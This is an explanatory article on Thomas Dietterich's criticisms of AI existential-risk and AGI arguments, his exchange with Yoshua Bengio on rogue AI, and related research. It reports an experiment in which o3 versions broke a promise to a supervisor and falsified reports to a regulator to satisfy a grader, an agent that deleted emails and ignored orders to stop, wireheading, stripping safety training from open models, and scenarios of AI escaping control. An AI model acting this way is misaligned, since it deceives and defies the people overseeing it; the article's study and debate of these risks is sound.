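# Thomas Dietterich's criticism of existential-risk and AGI arguments, 2023–2025

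## Who Thomas Dietterich is and what the 2023 statements said

Thomas G. Dietterich (born 1954) is an American computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. In 2023 and 2024 he criticised two ideas that were gaining ground in public debate. The first was that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. He argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from more immediate threats. The second was that researchers should aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across all tasks. He argued that AGI was a poor goal.

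Two public statements set the terms of the debate in 2023. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a one-sentence statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dietterich had been writing and speaking about such fears since at least 2014. His earlier work is longer and more qualified than a social media post can be, so it is a good place to start.

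### Research and career

Dietterich joined Oregon State in 1985. His best-known work concerns ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models so that their separate errors partly cancel. One ensemble method he invented, error-correcting output coding, adapts a technique from telecommunications. Suppose a program has to sort pictures into ten classes. Each class gets its own string of ones and zeros, a separate classifier predicts each digit, and the program picks the class whose string is closest to the predicted one. If every pair of strings differs in at least seven places, the program still picks the right class when three of the classifiers are wrong.

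Dietterich told the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI that the achievement he was proudest of was MAXQ (*Interview with Thomas Dietterich*, ACM SIGAI, 2019). MAXQ is a method for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that breaks a large task into a hierarchy of subtasks. The value of choosing a subtask is the expected reward while it runs plus the expected reward from finishing the larger task afterwards. A program can learn these pieces separately and reuse them.

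Much of his applied work has been in ecology, on problems such as bird migration and wildfire management. He has also worked on what he calls robust AI, systems that keep working in situations nobody prepared them for. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a 2015 Communications of the ACM video, he gave the example of a medical system whose patient has a new disease, and called such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge. Part of his answer is to give a system a model of its own competence, so that it can detect cases beyond that competence.

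Dietterich also told ACM SIGAI that teams doing dangerous work should run as "high-reliability organisations", a term from research on places like nuclear plants and operating theatres. Such teams watch constantly for anomalies and near misses, look for several explanations of each one, keep track of the whole situation, improvise when they must, and let whoever knows most about a decision make it, regardless of rank. He wanted any AI system in the team to follow the same practices and the human leader to keep moral responsibility.

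He also edited the journal *Machine Learning*, co-founded another journal, was founding president of the International Machine Learning Society, and has chaired the computer science section of arXiv, the online archive where AI researchers post papers, often before peer review. From 2014 to 2016 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. His criticism came from someone who had spent years studying how learning systems fail, though his background doesn't make him right about extinction.

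### The position Dietterich held in 2015

Dietterich was president of AAAI during an earlier wave of alarm. Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had voiced fears about AI, and Oregon State University's engineering magazine quoted Musk calling it "our biggest existential threat". Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

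Stauth's *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (2015), an Oregon State University press release of 24 March, put basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks ahead of machines running amok among the risks of AI. "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work," Dietterich told the university; a computer that beats people at chess can still make a wrong move. He considered self-aware machines bent on exterminating humans closer to science fiction than to fact. But he called the new attention to AI's risks "long-overdue", and the Future of Life Institute later recommended $200,000 for his project on detecting and explaining anomalies, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. The same institute organised the pause letter in 2023.

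Dietterich's fullest statement of his view from this period is *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), an opinion article he published with Eric Horvitz in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had been AAAI president before Dietterich, and the two had published a guest post on the subject in January, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the October article, they asked computer scientists to concentrate on five classes of risk: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects.

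On bugs, they pointed out that engineers already test autopilot and spacecraft software very carefully, and they wanted similar practices for AI. It is harder to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, especially in situations its designers did not foresee. One remedy they proposed was a second layer of software that watches the first, checks its actions against the designer's intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm.

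Cyberattacks matter more once AI makes high-stakes decisions, because attackers gain new ways to change what a system does, such as tampering with its training data or the preferences encoded in it. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted confidence that a system could survive a large-scale attack before anyone put it in charge of such decisions.

Dietterich and Horvitz use the name "Sorcerer's Apprentice" for a machine that does what it was told rather than what its user meant. In their example, a self-driving car is told to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and drives at 125 miles per hour. This is a small case of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many of the stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same theme. As a remedy, they proposed a system that reasons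 about what people want, stops to ask when unsure and always stays open to feedback.

Dietterich accepted the basic mechanism behind many existential-risk arguments. In 2019 he named *2001: A Space Odyssey* as the film that best depicts how AI could lead to bad outcomes, because its computer, HAL, kills the crew as a side effect of achieving the objective its makers programmed, not because it "go[es] rogue". He disagrees with people who fear extinction about whether this remains an ordinary engineering problem, one that designers can find and fix, as systems become more capable.

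Shared autonomy covers the handover of control between person and machine. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding the state of the aircraft. The same can happen with any system that returns control in a difficult situation to someone who has not been paying close attention. AI might also help by anticipating the handover and giving the person the critical information in time.

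The socioeconomic risks concern jobs and wealth. The two authors cited evidence that automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage, and said the answers lay partly outside computer science, in economic policy.

None of these five dangers requires a machine smarter than a person. Dietterich and Horvitz argued that the same is true of an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment that synthesises biological molecules. Such a system could be especially dangerous without careful oversight and failsafes, even if it were not particularly intelligent.

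*Rise of Concerns About AI* asked computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risks were judged "very small and far in the future". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The paper also called for deeper study of even temporary losses of control. The dispute in 2015 was therefore about priority and one particular scenario, not about whether to take the larger fear seriously.

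That scenario is a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, usually by AI improving AI. At the time, people usually called it an "intelligence explosion". Dietterich and Horvitz thought it conflicted with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms, but allowed that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) argued that a system would have to complete four steps to set off such an explosion. First, it would have to run experiments on the world, because in most sciences thought alone does not produce new knowledge. Second, it would have to use those experiments to discover new simplifying structures, the shortcuts that make hard problems tractable. Nearly all interesting reasoning problems are "NP-hard", which means that, as far as anyone knows, the computation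 needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size unless someone finds such a shortcut. Third, it would have to design new computing devices and algorithms that use these structures. Fourth, it would have to give those creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle.

Dietterich saw the danger in an automated designer giving autonomy to the systems it designs. He knew of no system that had done this, but he wrote that if it were repeated enough times, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can give its designs, and not giving autonomy to systems that people do not understand and cannot control.

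The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks, because hardness results of this kind concern exact answers in the worst case and apply to human reasoners as much as to machines. They are a reason to doubt unlimited growth, but not much reason to think growth would stop near the human level. The argument from autonomy is better, but it makes safety depend on what people choose to do. Dietterich thought the limits would be easy to impose, since engineers impose them every day when they test new devices, and he dismissed the idea of a "devious" system that talks people into giving it more resources as great science fiction. But an ordinary device under test does not try to persuade people to give it more resources, and its maker usually has no competitor who gains by being less strict.

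He had been sceptical of runaway self-improvement before. In *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, he did not rule it out but saw no evidence that it was likely. One reason, based on the machines of the time, was memory. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant he had worked on in the 2000s, ran for only about a week before it filled its disks. In the short term he worried about crime, such as malware that imitates a bank's customers or bots that spread false rumours to move share prices.

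### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Eight years later, the fears returned with the support of far more AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter of 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

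The letter covers a wider range of concerns than its reputation suggests. Its opening questions concern propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace people and "loss of control of our civilization". Its policy requests include AI regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Someone with Dietterich's 2015 priorities could consider most of these on their merits.

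When the letter came out with more than 1,100 names, Fortune (2023) noted that the Future of Life Institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By 5 May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Bart Selman, another former AAAI president; Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that the letter had spread on social media before its planned release and that some of the first names were false and malicious additions.

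The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. It does not call for a pause, propose a law, give a probability or explain how extinction would happen. People who disagreed on all of those could sign it, so the list of signatories is good evidence of how widely researchers shared the concern but poor evidence for any particular scenario.

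Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the statement at release. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, presented the statement as an addition to work on present harms in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments must "also" confront the possibility that future AIs could threaten human existence.

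Horvitz, who co-wrote the 2015 article with Dietterich, also signed the sentence about extinction. Signing was consistent with the article, because a person can think that bugs and cyberattacks deserve most of the work and still want governments to take the risk of extinction seriously.

Dietterich signed a different letter. Soon after the pause letter, nineteen current, incoming and former presidents of AAAI published what they called a "balanced perspective" on managing progress in AI. They mentioned neither a pause nor extinction. The dangers they listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs, and these overlap a good deal with the list from 2015. They asked for public research funding, university access to corporate models, sensible regulation of applications, and more study of both short-term and longer-term effects. Horvitz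 also signed this letter, and Selman signed all three documents, so at least some of the field's senior people saw no contradiction between them.

Most of what Dietterich himself said about the dispute is in short threads on X (called Twitter until July 2023). In one from May 2023, he responds to Bengio's account of how an AI system might go rogue. In another from April 2024, he attacks AGI as a goal. He was also one of six participants in a discussion published on 6 July 2023 by AIhub (2023), a website on AI research. Threads this short leave out definitions and caveats. His 2015 writings can fill some of these gaps as background, but they do not show that he still held all of those views in 2023.

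## The May 2023 reply to Yoshua Bengio on rogue AI

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which Bengio published on 22 May 2023, two months after the pause letter and eight days before the extinction statement, set out how people might lose control of a powerful AI system. Bengio had noticed that AI scientists disagreed deeply about the danger, and that it was often unclear how a catastrophe would come about. So he wrote his argument as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims, and answered some of the obvious objections. Dietterich replied to him on X on 24 May.

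### Bengio's argument

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A system capable of such harm fits the definition even if it never hurts anyone. Bengio did not think any system in 2023 was that dangerous.

Bengio started from two hypotheses. The first was that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines and people can work out the principles behind them. The second was that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally overtake people. It could copy itself onto other computers, pool what all the copies learned, and read far more than anyone can in a lifetime. It could also draw far more power. Bengio put the human brain at about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 graphics chips at around a million watts. He conceded that evolution has given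 brains useful learning tricks that AI systems still lacked.

If both hypotheses are true, people could build a superintelligent AI, one smarter than humans across the board, that pursues its own goals. Reinforcement learning already produces goal-directed systems, though less skilled ones. Bengio argued that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would be potentially rogue unless those goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity, and nobody knew how to guarantee that. So once researchers learn how to build a superintelligence, somebody could build a rogue one. In his example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that wipes out much of the population because humans are the main obstacle and nobody made clear enough what counts as harm.

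The logic is sound, partly because the conclusion is so modest. Any sufficiently capable autonomous system counts as potentially rogue until someone can guarantee its behaviour, so the argument doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio accepted that "could" does not mean "will", but answered that alignment remained unsolved, and that a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and people's interests would do more damage the more powerful the AI was. The case for worrying therefore depends on the ways he thought a rogue AI might appear.

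Bengio thought the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. Some people want to kill on a huge scale, out of hatred, ideology or psychosis, and are held back mostly by a lack of means. A nuclear bomb takes a great deal of money and expertise and destroys one city or region. A public recipe for rogue AI could let many more people cause much greater destruction, if the code and hardware were cheap enough. Bengio pointed out that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that hackers could write their own instructions for open-source models.

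A rogue AI could also arise by accident. An AI with a harmless goal may adopt a harmful subgoal. For example, a military system built to destroy an enemy's computers might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Or an AI might cheat to give itself maximum reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and stops eating. The AI could then put keeping that reward ahead of everything its designers wanted. Bengio compared this to a company that lobbies for laws that let it make more profit without doing more good.

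Competition makes such accidents more likely. Companies and armies copy whatever works, so if more autonomous systems work better, AI will tend to become more autonomous even though nobody set out to build something uncontrollable. Bengio also warned against making AI too human-like, and especially against giving it an instinct for survival.

Bengio wanted governments to ban autonomous, goal-directed systems more capable than GPT-4, through national laws and treaties, and to fund much more safety research. He thought the safest AI would have no agency and would only understand the world. He also hoped that less inequality, better education and mental health care, and an end to war would reduce the number of people who might want to build a rogue AI. Those aims are good but too broad to give a government much guidance about AI.

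### Dietterich's reply and his idea of safety culture

Dietterich's thread of 24 May ran to eleven posts. He opened by saying that Bengio made many good points, and that good tools, techniques and safety culture would reduce the risk of creating rogue systems accidentally. So he treated rogue AI as a real hazard, though his claim about reducing the risk did not address people who build a rogue AI on purpose.

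Bengio is not known to have replied to the thread, but his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* discusses objections he had heard "from different people". In it, he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

Safety culture is the set of habits and rules by which an organisation notices, reports and corrects hazards. Dietterich had written about it five years before the thread, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The paper begins with a dispute that followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in any system with enough complexity and feedback loops. Partly in reaction, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied how some organisations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid avoid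 catastrophes. They called them high-reliability organisations, and Dietterich later recommended this model to ACM SIGAI.

Besides studying near misses and letting experts decide, such organisations assume that their technology can fail in ways they have never seen. If nothing has gone wrong for a while, they take it as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They hire people with unusual training, rotate jobs and hold frequent adversarial reviews, so that someone is likely to offer a second explanation of an odd event. Teams practise responding to surprises, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Reports of anomalies go to the whole organisation instead of up a fixed chain of command, in the hope that they reach someone who understands them.

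*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) offers an explanation of how this can work despite Perrow's argument. A high-reliability organisation centralises its goals and culture but leaves decisions to people on the spot, so everyone works toward the same goals while the parts of the organisation stay loosely connected.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to take part in the organisation's safety work. He wanted them to watch themselves, their human colleagues and their surroundings for anomalies, and to combine several different models in case one has a critical error. They should also behave in ways their colleagues can predict, he argued, and pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. He also thought AI should monitor the organisation for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations when it found them.

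The remaining lesson, the strictest, is that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. Dietterich's example was face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. A careful police force could tolerate that many false alarms if officers checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the mistakes. But an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. Dietterich could not easily imagine an organisation that would make face recognition safe in that situation.

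### Which routes it would close

Safety culture helps most against harmful subgoals. A team that watches for side effects, takes near misses seriously and lets anyone stop the system has a fair chance of catching an AI that pursues its task in a way nobody wanted, as long as the early signs are visible and the system can still be stopped. Such failures are common in Dietterich's field, and later researchers have taken up the approach. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same research on high-reliability organisations to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

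Dietterich's proposal does less to address competition. Studying near misses and halting operations both take time, and a company that does them properly may lose to one that doesn't. The organisations in the original studies mostly had strong reasons to be careful and no rival about to overtake them. Dietterich's rule against deployment would solve this if everybody obeyed it, but someone would have to enforce it. Strict enforcement might keep many of the most powerful systems off the market, which is fairly close to the ban Bengio wanted.

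His 2018 paper also rests on its opening assumption, "Every AI system is deployed by a human organization," which is now outdated. By 2026 individuals were running agents on their own. According to Fortune (2026), Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, told her agent not to act without her approval. It began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her instructions to stop, so she had to shut it down. The damage was limited to her inbox, but there was no team around the agent to practise for surprises, and Yue knew more about the danger than almost any other user would. According to the same article, AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, have no obligation to report such incidents. Without reports, other people can't learn from a near miss.

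Safety culture does almost nothing to stop people from deliberately creating rogue AI, because it works only on people who want to be safe. A careful laboratory can help by guarding its models against theft, but it can do nothing about a model that anyone may download. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said he valued such open-weight models, which his own group uses for research, but that it is impossible to keep bad actors from using them. People can delete the lines of code that impose safety conditions, or retrain the model until its safety training no longer works.

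A good objection to Bengio is that by the time a lone killer can build a rogue AI, everyone else will have advanced AI too, and defenders will usually have more computers than the attacker. Bengio's argument compares a future AI with people who have no AI to help them. But the objection holds only if the defenders' AI is trustworthy, which brings back the alignment problem, and if defence is about as easy as attack, which may not be true of an engineered virus.

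### Evidence on reward-seeking

Safety culture depends on people being able to see that something is wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where they may not be able to. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It resembles Bengio's wireheading but is milder. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act identically.

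To tell them apart, the researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides in which the grader and somebody else have opposite preferences. One copy of a model might learn that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in a share *R*₁ of its answers and the second in a share *R*₂, the gap *R*₁ − *R*₂ measures how much more the model follows the grader than the leadership. For the main results, they used the difference in log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), because a share already near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

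They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either against an invented European law, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

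The starkest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise. After training on documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents instead said that the grader wants honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before training on any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it more honest, while the leadership's wishes had much less effect. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to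 a regulator.

The experiment has limits. These versions of o3 never had the safety training that released models get, most of the tasks involved code, and the trend in coding style was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The method is also imperfect, because when the researchers checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three sets out of four. Breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is also far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

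Still, this weakens the case that ordinary care will catch the problem. Developers usually train against unwanted behaviour, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward already gets full marks, so the training has nothing to correct. Good results on safety tests may mean only that the model has learned what the tests reward. Dietterich's high-reliability organisations would at least be suspicious of a clean record. The study is also an example of what he asked for in May 2023, since a new tool exposed the problem, although it has not yet produced a fix.

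Bengio has tried to address the problem by changing how AI is trained. His later design, Scientist AI, learns to model what is true rather than to give answers that people would rate highly. The usual objection was that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Bengio now believes he can turn it into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If that works, it would remove a cause of accidents that organizations with a safety culture can only watch for, but it would not stop someone who prefers to build a dangerous system.

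### Takeoff and the pace of AI research

Safety culture also takes time, because people have to study one failure before the next, larger one arrives. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this. No developed argument about takeoff has turned up in Dietterich's work from 2023 to 2025. The four steps he set out in 2015 are still a useful checklist: experiment, discovery, design, and handing autonomy and resources to the new designs.

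By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of this work, with people still in charge. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured "time horizons" for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

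Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Of the items on Dietterich's checklist, models are probably weakest at discovery, which requires a researcher to choose a promising direction long before anyone can tell whether it was right.

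The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious criticism. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, so it is badly misleading to read METR's horizons as a description of everyday work.

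METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined, from inside one company, whether AI already speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

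Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. One estimate with such a wide range is weak support for that conclusion. A doubling of speed is not a fast takeoff, and people at Anthropic still decide what its systems may do and how much computing power they get. In 2015, Dietterich saw human control over these decisions as the safeguard. But a laboratory that moves twice as fast has half as long to learn from each near miss, unless it also speeds up its safety work or chooses to slow down.

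## The July 2023 discussion: distraction, motives and nearer threats

Dietterich was blunter six weeks after his thread on rogue AI, when AIhub's informal round table, the "coffee corner", discussed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the argument around them. He spoke only twice, for a few hundred words in all, but this is the fullest known statement of his objections from that year. He made four logically independent claims: that talk of extinction is a distraction, that the risk is very hard to assess, that the people behind the two statements had something to gain, and that the new dangers are deepfakes and fraud.

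### The distraction argument

Dietterich began by agreeing with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, that existential-risk talk is "a distraction and a diversion" from more immediate threats. Many others thought so too. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* later disputed. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it did not rule out catastrophe.

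In his FAQ, Bengio called the argument a very important point but denied that anyone has to choose between addressing present and future harms. He argued that nobody would ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought governments need much the same measures, such as audits and tests for harm, for biased systems today and dangerous ones later. He also thought the alarm about extinction was already doing more to get present harms regulated than any earlier campaign had, and pointed to recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

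The climate analogy only partly works. Droughts and rising seas share a cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. A fake voice on the telephone and an AI that escapes its makers' control have less in common, and a regulator with a small staff has to decide which to work on first. Still, the pause letter's own proposals included watermarks on synthetic content and liability for harm, which would help with deepfakes if they work at all.

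The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the extinction statement although he had reason to fear it might draw attention away from climate change. When Fortune asked him about this in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Researchers can measure whether extinction stories make people care less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI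 as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not make them rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm. The immediate-harm rating also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group in the third experiment, people thought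 immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result gave some support to Dietterich's view. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, well within chance. The second result was therefore probably a fluke, though it is a reason to prefer Hoes's later wording to the paper's unqualified title. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

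Reading five headlines, as participants in the experiments did, is very different from working for a year in a ministry that has just hired people to work on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms. Settling this would require tracking grants, hiring and legislation from before the release of GPT-4 to well after it. Dietterich was partly addressing fellow researchers about what their community should think about, and the experiments did not test research agendas.

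The political evidence is less rigorous, but it has persuaded at least one prominent critic. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, responded to the experiments by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his reasons. Narayanan separates the claim that individuals get distracted from the claim that the coalitions lobbying for policy do, and he thinks events have not supported either claim. In his view, since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. No comparable statement from Dietterich has turned up.

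The same post argues that, if anything, AI ethics has hurt AI safety, because the association made "safety" a dirty word in Washington. Two readers raised fair objections. One replied that the experiments never tested whether attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk. The other said the results may hold only for people with a passing interest, since committed members of each camp can be very dismissive of the other.

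If existential risk diverted governments' attention, it did not do so for long. International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 focused on safety, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*.

Dietterich could make a better case for talking about nearer harms by arguing that people respond to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives campaigners a reason to change their messages, whatever they think the largest risk is.

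### When, not if

Dietterich's second complaint was that existential threats are very hard to assess. He said that climate change and synthetic biology might also be existential threats, and that he did not know which was more likely. He added that extinction is "a matter of when, not if", because he had learned from working with ecologists that every species goes extinct with probability one.

That is true, but it settles very little, because the disagreement is all about when extinction might happen. Suppose a typical species lasts about a million years and faces the same danger in every century. The chance of extinction in any one century is then 1 − *e*^(−100/1,000,000), or about 0.01%. People who worry about AI think the risk is far higher and falls within a lifetime or two.

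Hoes and Gilardi cite an often-quoted survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That is 500 times the background risk for a century. The comparison is rough, because the survey figure is not a rate per century and the researchers have no special training in forecasting extinctions. Respondents may also have chosen 5% to avoid saying zero. But even if the true probability were fifty times lower, at 0.1%, it would still be ten times the background risk for a century.

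Some insiders now give much higher probabilities over much shorter periods. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The background rate for a decade is 0.001%, so Hubinger's figure is over ten thousand times as high. It is one person's judgment, and Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. But the argument that humanity will die out eventually doesn't answer Hubinger's estimate, because his estimate covers only the next decade.

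The ecological evidence may even help the other side. Bengio points out in his FAQ that over 900 species have gone extinct in the last 500 years, and that smarter species can wipe out less smart ones without meaning to. Stuart Russell's example is the gorilla, which people are driving towards extinction in pursuit of other goals. Extinction rates are not constant, and the arrival of a more capable competitor is one thing that raises them. The analogy proves nothing about AI, because whether an AI would be such a competitor is the point in dispute, but it does make the million-year average a poor guide to the next hundred years.

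Dietterich's point about assessment holds up much better. Bengio tried to make the problem manageable by breaking it into four questions, each assuming no major change in regulation. What is the probability *P*(A) that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford? If they do, what is the probability *P*(B) that someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic, and *P*(C) that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned? And if either happens, what is the probability *P*(D) that existing defences protect us? The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

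*P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × [1 − *P*(D)].

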